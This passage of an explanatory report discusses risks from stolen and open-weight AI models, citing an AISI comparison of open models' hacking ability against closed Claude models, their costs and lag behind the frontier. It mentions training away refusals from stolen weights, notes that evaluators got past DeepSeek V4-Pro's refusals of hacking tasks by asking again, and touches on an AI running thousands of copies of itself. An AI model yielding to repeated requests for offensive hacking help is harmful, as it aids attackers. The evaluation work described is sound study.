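Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and try to train away its refusals. The thief still needs suitable computers and people who can operate the model, and may lack the scaffolding behind its best scores. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that poor scaffolding can take away a large part of a model's score. The stolen copy also stops improving unless the thief can train it further, so its lead over publicly available models shrinks.

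Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give the public much of the same freedom legally. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on single hacking skills, but only like Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on complete attacks. The lag was four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for most of 2025.

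DeepSeek V4-Pro was more uneven. It matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on single skills, but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. An attack that used 100 million tokens cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model. The low price doesn't make up for the missing ability if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

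DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but the institute got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Developers of open models also can't monitor private copies, ban users or withdraw a model after release.

A home computer can run a fairly capable model. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. Such a machine would be much more useful to a criminal who needs one assistant and can accept slow output than to an AI that needs to run thousands of fast copies of itself.

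If open models stay four to seven months behind, one will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so catching up could take longer. AISI measured the lag only for hacking, and an open model that catches up in hacking could still be behind in persuasion or long-range planning.
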